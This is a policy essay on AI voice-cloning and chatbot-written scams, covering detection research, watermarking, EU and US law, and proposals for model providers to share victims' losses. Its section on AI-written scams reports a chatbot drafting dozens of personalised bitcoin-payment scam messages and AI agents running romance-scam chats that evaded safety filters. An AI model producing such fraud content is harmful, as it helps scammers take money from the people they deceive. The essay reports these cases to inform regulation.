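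Some scams are also hard for a filter to detect. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes how Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, got a call from his "son", who said in tears that he had been in a car accident and was in jail. Another man, posing as the son's lawyer, then told Schildhorn to wire the money. Only the first voice had to sound like someone Schildhorn knew, and a script about an accident need not mention money.

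A service could catch more of these by combining signals. A tearful accident script is weak evidence of fraud by itself, but stronger evidence when it comes from an hour-old account that has cloned one private person's voice and made nothing else.

ElevenLabs says its automated systems can block some scam content before anyone hears it. Hassan asked the company for figures on how well its safeguards work, including how many users it had banned for scams and how many attempts to clone a voice without consent it had caught before the clone was made. She also asked what share of attempts to clone blocked voices it had stopped. The company's 2026 account of its safeguards includes none of these figures.

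### Knowing the customer and keeping records

Identity checks can deter scammers who fear being traced. ElevenLabs says it can trace a clip to the account that made it. A verified name and a payment card on that account would help police identify the scammer, but an invented name and a free email address may not. Scammers can get around identity checks by using stolen documents or paying someone to open an account, as they already do with banks.

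Identity checks require honest users to give up some time and privacy, and people without standard documents may be unable to sign up. Keeping records adds another risk, because a data breach could expose every sample and script a company has stored. Consumer Reports recommended that voice-cloning companies identify their customers and keep as little data as possible. These aims conflict, but a company can partly meet both, for example by recording which account made a clip and deleting the original voice sample.

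Tracing also requires a recording of the scam, and few people record an unexpected phone call. Hassan describes a New York man who went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. Victims said the callers had used AI to copy their relatives' voices, but her letter does not name any service that made the copies.

### How well people recognise a clone

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), which Hassan cites in her letters, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid asked people to compare voice clones with recordings of the real speakers. Listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real, they identified clones as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

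In a 2025 study in *PLOS ONE* by Nadine Lavan and colleagues, listeners could hardly tell cloned voices from genuine ones, judging 58% of the clones and 62% of the genuine voices to be human. Participants did better in a 2023 experiment by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, in which 529 people spotted 73% of fakes. The older software used to make those fakes may explain the difference, although the tasks also differed.

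These participants were calm, were listening to strangers, and knew that some of the voices might be artificial. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better, which should help her, but she hears it over a phone line, distorted by crying, while she is frightened and has no reason to suspect a fake. Schildhorn told senators that he had been "in action mode". He kept his money because his real son rang him before he sent it.

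### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the audio that people can't hear but software can detect, and it places almost no burden on honest users. ElevenLabs has started using SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, and PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* dates the announcement to May 2026. According to Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, the mark survives trimming, changes of speed and conversion to another file type.

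A phone call can damage audio more than those edits do. Ordinary phone lines discard the highest and lowest frequencies and compress what remains, and background noise can mask more of it. In a 2025 study, *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 types of distortion, and none survived all of them. The study gives reason to doubt claims of general robustness, but it doesn't show how SynthID performs on a phone line because SynthID was not among the nine.

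A watermark also helps only if someone checks for it, so watermarks are more promising against fake ads than against phone calls that imitate relatives. ElevenLabs lets anyone upload a clip to its free detector, but a mother who gets a live call in her daughter's cloned voice has no clip to upload. A platform can check much more easily because it receives an ad, such as the deepfake Musk ad, as a complete file. It can scan the ad before anyone sees it and hold it if the advertiser has not disclosed that it is artificial.

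### Detectors that need no watermark

Other detectors look for traces that speech software leaves by accident. They can work on audio from companies that don't add watermarks, but they make more mistakes than watermark detectors. Since 2023, ElevenLabs has offered a classifier that recognises only audio made with ElevenLabs tools, so a negative result does not show that a clip is genuine.

In 2021, the ASVspoof research competition tested fake-speech detectors on real and fake speech sent over phone and internet-call systems. The best entry had an equal error rate of about 1.3%, meaning that when it was set to miss 1.3% of fakes, it also wrongly flagged 1.3% of real speech. In a separate task, with compressed audio and fakes from less familiar sources, the best rate was about 15.6%. This suggests that unfamiliar cloning software can be a bigger problem for detectors than transmission over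 a call.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested deepfake detectors on material that had circulated online, including 56.5 hours of audio. Open-source detectors scored 48% lower on this audio than on earlier benchmarks, using a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts.

Even a good detector of cloned voices would raise many false alarms if phone networks ran it on every call, because so few calls are scams. For example, if 100 out of a million calls used a cloned voice, a detector that caught 90% of clones and wrongly flagged 1% of real voices would flag 90 scams and about 10,000 honest callers.

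A voice-clone detector would be much more useful if the phone network ran it only when a bank was already suspicious of a payment. If 50 of 1,000 calls made during suspicious payments used a cloned voice, the detector would flag 45 scams and about 10 honest callers. The network and the bank would need to work together within minutes and have legal permission to analyse the call.

### What the EU requires

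Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marks must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.

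Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for art and satire. Providers must also make sure people know when they are talking directly to an AI system, unless it is obvious. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Scammers will ignore the duty to disclose in Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The marking duty matters more for fraud because it falls on the company that supplies the tool, including providers outside Europe if they sell their systems there. But Article 50 does not require phone networks or banks to look for the marks. It also does not require providers to check consent, so a company can comply while letting users clone anyone they like.

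### Scams written by AI

Text scams need no voice sample, so consent checks can't prevent them. For *Scamplified*, Winters tested ChatGPT by asking for urgent messages requesting payment in bitcoin. The chatbot wrote 30 versions for people in different American cities, some naming real local hospitals, and then expanded the set to 100. The test shows how quickly someone could personalise a scam in 2025, but a single conversation can't establish how often the chatbot would have refused.

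Fred Heiding and colleagues tested how well such messages work in a 2024 experiment with 101 people. AI software researched each person online and wrote them an email, and 54% clicked the link. Emails by human experts did equally well but took much more labour, while 12% clicked the link in generic phishing emails. In 2025, Heiding and Reuters sent phishing emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11% clicked. No group received emails written by people, so the study doesn't show whether AI made the emails more effective.

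In his 2026 testimony, Winters cites 2025 Columbia University research that found AI writes about half of all spam. Much spam is ordinary advertising, so the share of scams written by AI may differ.

AI agents can also keep a conversation going. LoveGPT, a toolkit that Winters describes, connects ChatGPT to dating apps and chats with several targets at once. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues had people message either a human or an AI agent for a week. At the end, 46% of those messaging the agent did what it asked, compared with 18% of those messaging a human. The safety filters the researchers tested flagged none of the romance-scam conversations, probably because most messages in such a scam are ordinary friendly chat.

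AI companies have found scammers using their products. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot for romance scams that used its Claude models, among others, and had more than 10,000 monthly users. That October, OpenAI reported banning accounts that appeared to belong to scam operations in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. These reports include only misuse the companies detected and chose to publish, so they don't show how much went undetected.

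### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all of these safeguards work only if a company runs the model for its users. A developer that publishes a model for download never receives the voice sample, the script or the audio, and has no user accounts to suspend.

The developer of an open-source model can still limit it to a fixed set of voices before release, or make it add a watermark. Resemble AI included a watermark in Chatterbox, a free cloning model it released in 2025. The AI Act's marking duty also applies to open-source systems, but users who control the software can alter it, so the mark is less dependable than on a hosted service.

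Developers can't reliably withdraw a model after publishing it. Microsoft published a speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025. The next month it disabled the model's code page, saying that people had used the model in ways the company had not intended, but others had already made copies.

A company that offers another developer's downloadable model on its own website and charges for access can see everything the operator of a hosted service normally sees, so it can check consent and screen scripts even though the original developer can't. This difference in what each company can do will affect who should pay when a safeguard fails.

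One objection to regulating hosted services is that scammers will switch to downloadable models. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged to Claburn that open-source software complicates matters, but still thought it worthwhile to push American companies to do better. Her view seems right for scammers who have no technical skill and want a cheap clone in five minutes. But the organised groups behind many investment scams could presumably hire someone to run a model.

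The amount of fraud that better safeguards would prevent depends on how many scammers now use hosted services and would not switch to other tools. Nobody seems to have good figures on either. Investigators could start to find out by checking recovered scam recordings for watermarks and asking the major services whether they made the audio. This would also show which companies' safeguards fail most often.

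## Extending loss sharing to AI model providers

A victim of an AI-enabled scam has almost no chance of recovering money from the company whose software made the fake. No court appears to have ordered a model provider to repay a scam victim, and no major case seems to be pending. Several proposals would change this, and most of the rules governments have applied to banks and platforms could be adapted to model providers. The hardest problem is evidence, because victims rarely know which tool made the fake voice.

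### What an American or British victim can claim

If an American mother sends a scammer $20,000 after hearing her daughter's cloned voice, her most obvious claim against the voice-cloning service is negligence. She would have to show that the service owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty by not checking for consent, and that the breach caused her loss.

The duty is hard to establish. American courts seldom make a business pay for a stranger's crime against someone who isn't its customer, and they are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the victim has lost only money. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), a man sued banks for "negligent enablement of imposter fraud" after they issued credit cards to an impostor using his name. South Carolina's highest court accepted that the harm was foreseeable but held that the banks owed him no duty because he had no relationship with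 them.

New Hampshire's highest court was more willing to find a duty that year, in *Remsburg v. Docusearch*. An online information broker had sold a woman's workplace address to a man who was stalking her, and he killed her there. The court held that the broker owed her reasonable care because stalking and identity theft were foreseeable risks of its business. A service that sells a stranger a copy of a private person's voice creates a similar risk. But the broker owed this duty to the person whose information it sold, who corresponds to the daughter rather than the mother. The case also involved a death, not a financial loss.

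British victims face a similar obstacle. Lui and Miglionico's *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams* describes a 2025 case involving Santander UK. The court accepted that a bank can foresee harm to scam victims once it knows fraudsters have used one of its accounts, but found that the bank owed them no duty because its relationship with them was too remote. A model provider's relationship with victims is even more remote because it never handles their money.

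Product liability lets people sue the maker of a defective product without proving negligence. In the United States, it generally covers physical injury and property damage, but not purely financial losses. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about the design of Character.AI's chatbot app, in a suit over a teenager's suicide. A scam victim would also have to explain why a voice-cloning tool is defective when it copies voices accurately, as intended. Her best argument is probably that the tool is defective because it doesn't check for the speaker's consent, much as a working saw can be defective because it lacks a guard.

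People have had more success suing companies that copied their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue some of their claims against Lovo, one of the services Consumer Reports tested. Their case, like Kehl's against Meta, could compensate the people who were imitated but not anyone deceived by a clone.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that companies run online for customers. Lui and Miglionico argue that victims could therefore hold the makers of deepfake software accountable for their losses.

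The Directive is unlikely to help most scam victims recover their money. It compensates people for death, personal injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. Under its recitals, purely economic loss, such as the $20,000 the mother sent, does not by itself trigger liability. She could claim for a medically recognised psychological injury, but she would have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury.

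In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The proposal would not have created a new right to compensation for financial loss, and a victim would still have needed to know whose system the scammer used. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

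### The rule the FTC dropped

The clearest American attempt to make toolmakers responsible was the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), a proposed amendment to its impersonation rule. It would have banned firms from supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, someone would use for illegal impersonation. It would also have extended the rule to cover impersonating individuals. Seven consumer organisations supported it, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Support Proposed Rule to Establish Legal Liability for AI Fraud* (2024).

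Technology groups objected, and a notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists their arguments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed the FTC's claim that the amendment would impose no compliance costs because supplying the means of deception was already illegal. Three trade associations asked whether firms would have to police misuse of their products, and whether this would discourage useful ones. In December 2024 the FTC dropped the part about suppliers. It continued to consider the ban on impersonating individuals, but does not appear to have finalized it. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice* calls on the agency to resume that work.

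A year later, the FTC set aside its settlement with Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, a supplier may be liable if it provided deceptive marketing material, sold an inherently deceptive product, or knew or had reason to know that a particular customer would use its product to deceive people. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The FTC now considered this insufficient, because its complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone used the reviews illegally.

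Voice cloning has legitimate uses, so a case against a cloning service would probably depend on what it knew. If a service's filter flags a script in which a crying grandchild asks for bail, the service may have reason to suspect that customer, while a service without a filter can say that it noticed nothing. A test based on knowledge can therefore favor providers that don't look for scams, unless the law also requires them to look.

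The Consumer Federation of America's complaint about Speechify is a request to regulators rather than a lawsuit, and consumers can't sue under the section of the FTC Act it relies on. Other suppliers have had to pay victims when there was good evidence that they knew about the fraud. Winters cites the data company Epsilon, which agreed in 2021 to pay $127.5 million to victims after selling lists of vulnerable older people to scammers.

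### Proposals to make providers pay

Lui and Miglionico want scammers, software developers and social media platforms to share losses according to how much each contributed. A developer would be liable for negligence if, for example, it didn't obtain consent before processing a real person's voice. Developers and platforms would also need a licence before using such software. Lui and Miglionico don't set fixed shares, and they concede that dividing responsibility would be difficult and that victims would struggle to prove what went wrong. Their proposal is therefore more useful as an argument for involving model providers than as a way to compensate victims.

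The Consumer Federation of America supports a much stricter rule. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would make a chatbot provider liable for any injury its product causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. The federation wrote the model bill with two other advocacy groups, and more than 50 organisations endorse it, including Consumer Action and National Nurses United. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a version in Congress in July 2026, and legislators in nine states introduced versions that year.

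It is unclear whether the bill would help the mother. The bill defines a user as "any natural person", which could include someone who only heard the output. But a judge might expect a user to have used the product. The bill also covers only systems that simulate conversation. An AI agent that phones people would qualify, but a tool that reads typed text aloud in a cloned voice might not.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, fits scams better. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. It counts financial injury as harm, which removes a major obstacle in existing product law. A victim would still have to show that a defect in a particular developer's system caused the loss. Both federal bills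 lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

The federation's Scamplified also recommends denying Section 230 protection to generative AI companies, as a bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would do. Hany Farid, one of the researchers who tested how well people recognise voice clones, told senators that a company that lets users clone anyone's voice by ticking a box is "on the hook" for the result (Mondaq's *Senators Hold Hearing on AI Fraud and Scams*).

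### The case against provider liability

The FTC's Rytr order quotes its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who argued that the original case could equally condemn makers of "pencils, paper, printers, computers". On this view, the person who commits fraud should answer for it, and a useful tool does not become illegal because someone might misuse it. This is a good objection to making every AI company pay for every scam. It is weaker against a voice-cloning service that has the recording and the script and could ask for consent, since a pencil maker has no comparable chance to intervene.

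Opponents also worry that providers will be judged in hindsight. Once a scam has succeeded, the warning signs in a script may look obvious, but a service that makes millions of clips can't have staff read every script. An unclear standard could drive out small developers while large ones hire more lawyers. It could also lead services to refuse customers with unusual needs, such as people who have lost their voices. A precise list of required safeguards, like Singapore's for banks, would reduce this uncertainty.

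Known losses are small, which is another reason for caution. The FBI's figure of just over $5 million for AI-related calls by fake relatives is probably far too low, but a rule that cost honest users hundreds of millions of dollars would need better evidence of the harm it prevents.

### A $20,000 loss under four rules

Suppose the mother's bank refunds her $20,000. Whether the bank can then recover any of that money depends on the law. The other firms involved are a hosted voice-cloning service and the phone network that carried the call. The table assumes that the bank knows which service made the clone, and that the bank and the phone network both complied with the law.

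| Rule and circumstances | Cloning service pays | Phone network pays | Bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $6,667 | $6,667 | $6,667 |
| Liability for a missing safeguard; the service had no consent check | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Liability for a missing safeguard; the service had the check | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Recourse after notice; the service ignored a clear notice | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
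| Recourse after notice; the service had no notice | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Fund financed by a levy on cloning services | Its annual levy | $0 | $0 |

Equal shares are simple and give every firm some reason to prevent scams. But the service would gain from a control only if the control cost less than a third of the losses it prevented. The service's share would also fall whenever the law added another firm. For example, if the receiving bank had to contribute, each firm would pay $5,000.

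Liability for a missing safeguard resembles the chip-card rule. The service has a strong reason to install an approved consent check, because that would spare it liability for the $20,000. But consent checks vary in quality, whereas a chip terminal either reads a chip or doesn't. The rule would have to specify what a check must do, or a weak one like Speechify's might be enough to escape liability.

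The EU plans to let fraud losses be recovered from platforms that were notified of a scam and failed to act. This approach would work poorly for voice cloning. Anyone who finds a fake bank page can report its address, but a person whose voice has been cloned may not know the clone exists. Notices would mainly help against scammers who keep using the same voice-cloning account after a victim or a bank reports it.

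A fund can pay the mother without anyone identifying the cloning service. If 1,000 voice-clone scams a year took $20,000 each, refunds would cost $20 million a year. If cloning services had combined annual sales of $500 million, a 4% levy on those sales would cover all the refunds. A service with a tenth of the sales would pay $2 million a year whether or not scammers used it.

A flat levy gives each service only a weak reason to improve. If the service with a tenth of sales prevents one scam, the total levy falls by $20,000, but that service saves only $2,000 and its competitors save the rest. The fund could strengthen the incentive by charging services with poor safeguards more. Lui and Miglionico cite a similar idea from the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar, who would make people with worse safety records pay a larger share of the harm. The fund's staff could rate cloning services by trying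 to copy a voice without permission, as Consumer Reports did.

Someone would also have to determine which claims involved a cloned voice. If the fund refunded only those claims, people deceived by a human impersonator would have a reason to say the voice was artificial. Refunding everyone deceived by a fake relative would be fairer to victims, but it would charge AI companies for scams that did not use AI.

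### When investigators can trace only one scam in 20

Three of these rules require someone to identify the cloning service, and few victims have even a recording of the call.

If a service owes a third of each $20,000 loss but investigators can trace only 5% of scams, it expects to pay 5% of $6,667, or about $333 per scam. If a consent check cost the service $1,000 for every scam it prevented, society would save $20,000 for each $1,000 spent. The service would buy the check if it paid a third of every loss, but not if it expected to pay only $333 per scam.

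The standard economic remedy is to increase the payment in the cases that investigators trace. In a 1998 article, "Punitive Damages", the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell explain that damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the firm will have to pay. Here, dividing the service's $6,667 share by 5% gives $133,333. Paying that in one case out of 20 costs the service an average of $6,667 per scam, which restores its full one-third share.

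| Scams that investigators can trace | Expected cost per scam without a multiplier | Multiplier needed | Payment per traced scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $333 | 20 | $133,333 |
| 20% | $1,333 | 5 | $33,333 |
| 50% | $3,333 | 2 | $13,333 |

Paying $133,333 to someone who lost $20,000 would invite staged scams. The law could avoid this by sending the extra money to a fund for victims whose scams investigators cannot trace. Of 100 scams that cost $2 million in total, investigators would trace five, and the services involved in those five would pay about $667,000, enough to refund a third of the total loss.

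A harder objection to answer is that a fixed multiplier punishes services for being easy to trace. Suppose watermarks and good records let investigators trace 20% of the scams made with one service, but only 1% of those made with a careless competitor. With a multiplier of 20, the traceable service would pay an average of $26,667 per scam, more than the whole loss, while the careless one would pay $1,333. A fair multiplier would be five for the first service and 100 for its competitor, but a court can't calculate these without knowing how many untraced scams people made with each service.

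There are also legal limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, though it has accepted that a higher ratio may be justified when the harm is hard to detect. A large multiplier also makes errors expensive, since a service that investigators wrongly identified would owe $133,333 for a scam it had nothing to do with.

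Courts have sometimes divided losses among companies without tracing each loss to the company that caused it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so California's highest court allowed them to recover from manufacturers according to market share. But the pills were essentially identical, while some cloning services are much easier to misuse than others. Dividing scam losses by market share would charge careful and careless services at the same rate.

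It may be better to require watermarks and records that link each clip to an account, and to fine services that lack them. Tracing more scams would reduce the multiplier needed, and services would no longer gain by being hard to trace. A regulator could also test a service with a $5 account and fine it if it lacks a consent check. The regulator would not need to trace any particular scam to the service, though the fine would not by itself compensate victims.

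### Providers too small to pay

A start-up with $400,000 could pay for only three traced scams at $133,333 each. After that it would be judgment-proof, like most scammers, so larger penalties would not deter it. Its owners could also close the company and open another.

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. An insurer would have to pay the claims, so it would want to test a service's safeguards before setting a price. Suppose scammers would use a service for 60 scams a year without a consent check and six with one. If 5% of scams were traced and no multiplier applied, the check would cut the service's expected payments from about $20,000 to $2,000 a year. With the multiplier, it would cut them from $400,000 to $40,000, so the insurer could offer a discount of about $360,000 to a service that installed the check.

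However, insurers may not want this business, because they have little data to price it with. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If insurance were compulsory but nobody sold it, the requirement would effectively ban small providers.

An industry fund could pay claims that a failed provider cannot. Lui and Miglionico mention a proposal by the law professor Yesha Yadav for securities exchanges to contribute to a shared fund that would cover claims one exchange could not pay. Cloning services could do the same, and would then have a reason to check on each other. But careful services would pay for careless ones, so the fund would need the power to inspect its members and expel those with poor safeguards.

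### Scammers who switch tools

Stricter rules for hosted services could push scammers to models they can download or to services abroad. Suppose consent checks stopped 100 scams on American services, each of which would have taken $20,000, but scammers carried out 60 of them with other tools. Victims would save $800,000 rather than $2 million. Investigators would also lose any useful records that the hosted services could have kept of those 60 scams.

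The law can limit this displacement by making whoever runs a model responsible for it, including companies that sell access to a model someone else developed. It can also regulate the websites that distribute models. Starting in January 2027, California's AB 853 will bar these sites from knowingly offering generative AI systems that don't add the hidden marks state law requires. Consumer Reports supported the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. The law should make unmarked models harder for casual scammers to find, though it won't affect copies they already have.

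Making a model's original developer pay for scam losses involving any downloaded copy would be much harsher than charging a company that sells access to the model. A university laboratory that releases a speech model earns nothing from later users and can't check what they do with it. The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A similar exemption from loss sharing is reasonable if a company that later sells access to the model takes on the liability.

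The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. A reputable company might comply, but one that caters to criminals would not. Card networks could refuse to process payments for such a service, which might deter it more than a judgment it could ignore. Scammers could still pay in cryptocurrency, but ordinary customers probably wouldn't, so the service would lose much of its legitimate business.

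### Chatbots and innocent-looking messages

A cloned voice asking for bail is at least suspicious, but a chatbot asked to write "Hi Mum, this is my new number" is writing a message that thousands of honest people send. Requests to translate a romance scammer's greetings or polish a fake job advert may also contain no sign of fraud. Blocking all such requests would make the chatbot much less useful.

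Under a fixed share of losses, a chatbot provider could also pay for harm it did not cause. Suppose a scammer's own message would deceive 10 people, and a version written by a chatbot deceives 12, who lose $20,000 each. The chatbot caused $40,000 of the $240,000 in losses, but its provider would pay $80,000 under a one-third share. If a cloned voice instead raised the number of victims from two to 12, it would have caused $200,000 of the losses, but its provider would still pay only $80,000.

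It makes sense to start loss sharing with tools that copy real people's voices and faces, because consent is a clear test and the AI's contribution to the scam is likely to be large. Providers of general-purpose chatbots could be liable only when they ignore a specific warning or an obvious pattern, such as one account producing hundreds of messages telling different parents that their child has a new number, even if each message looks innocent on its own.

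Finding such patterns requires providers to keep records of what people ask their chatbots, which often includes private matters. The model bill by Winters and colleagues would generally let providers keep conversations for up to five years, but governments could demand them only with a wiretap warrant, which is harder to get than an ordinary search warrant. The warrant requirement would protect honest users' privacy, but it would also make scams harder to trace and so reduce what a careless provider could expect to pay.
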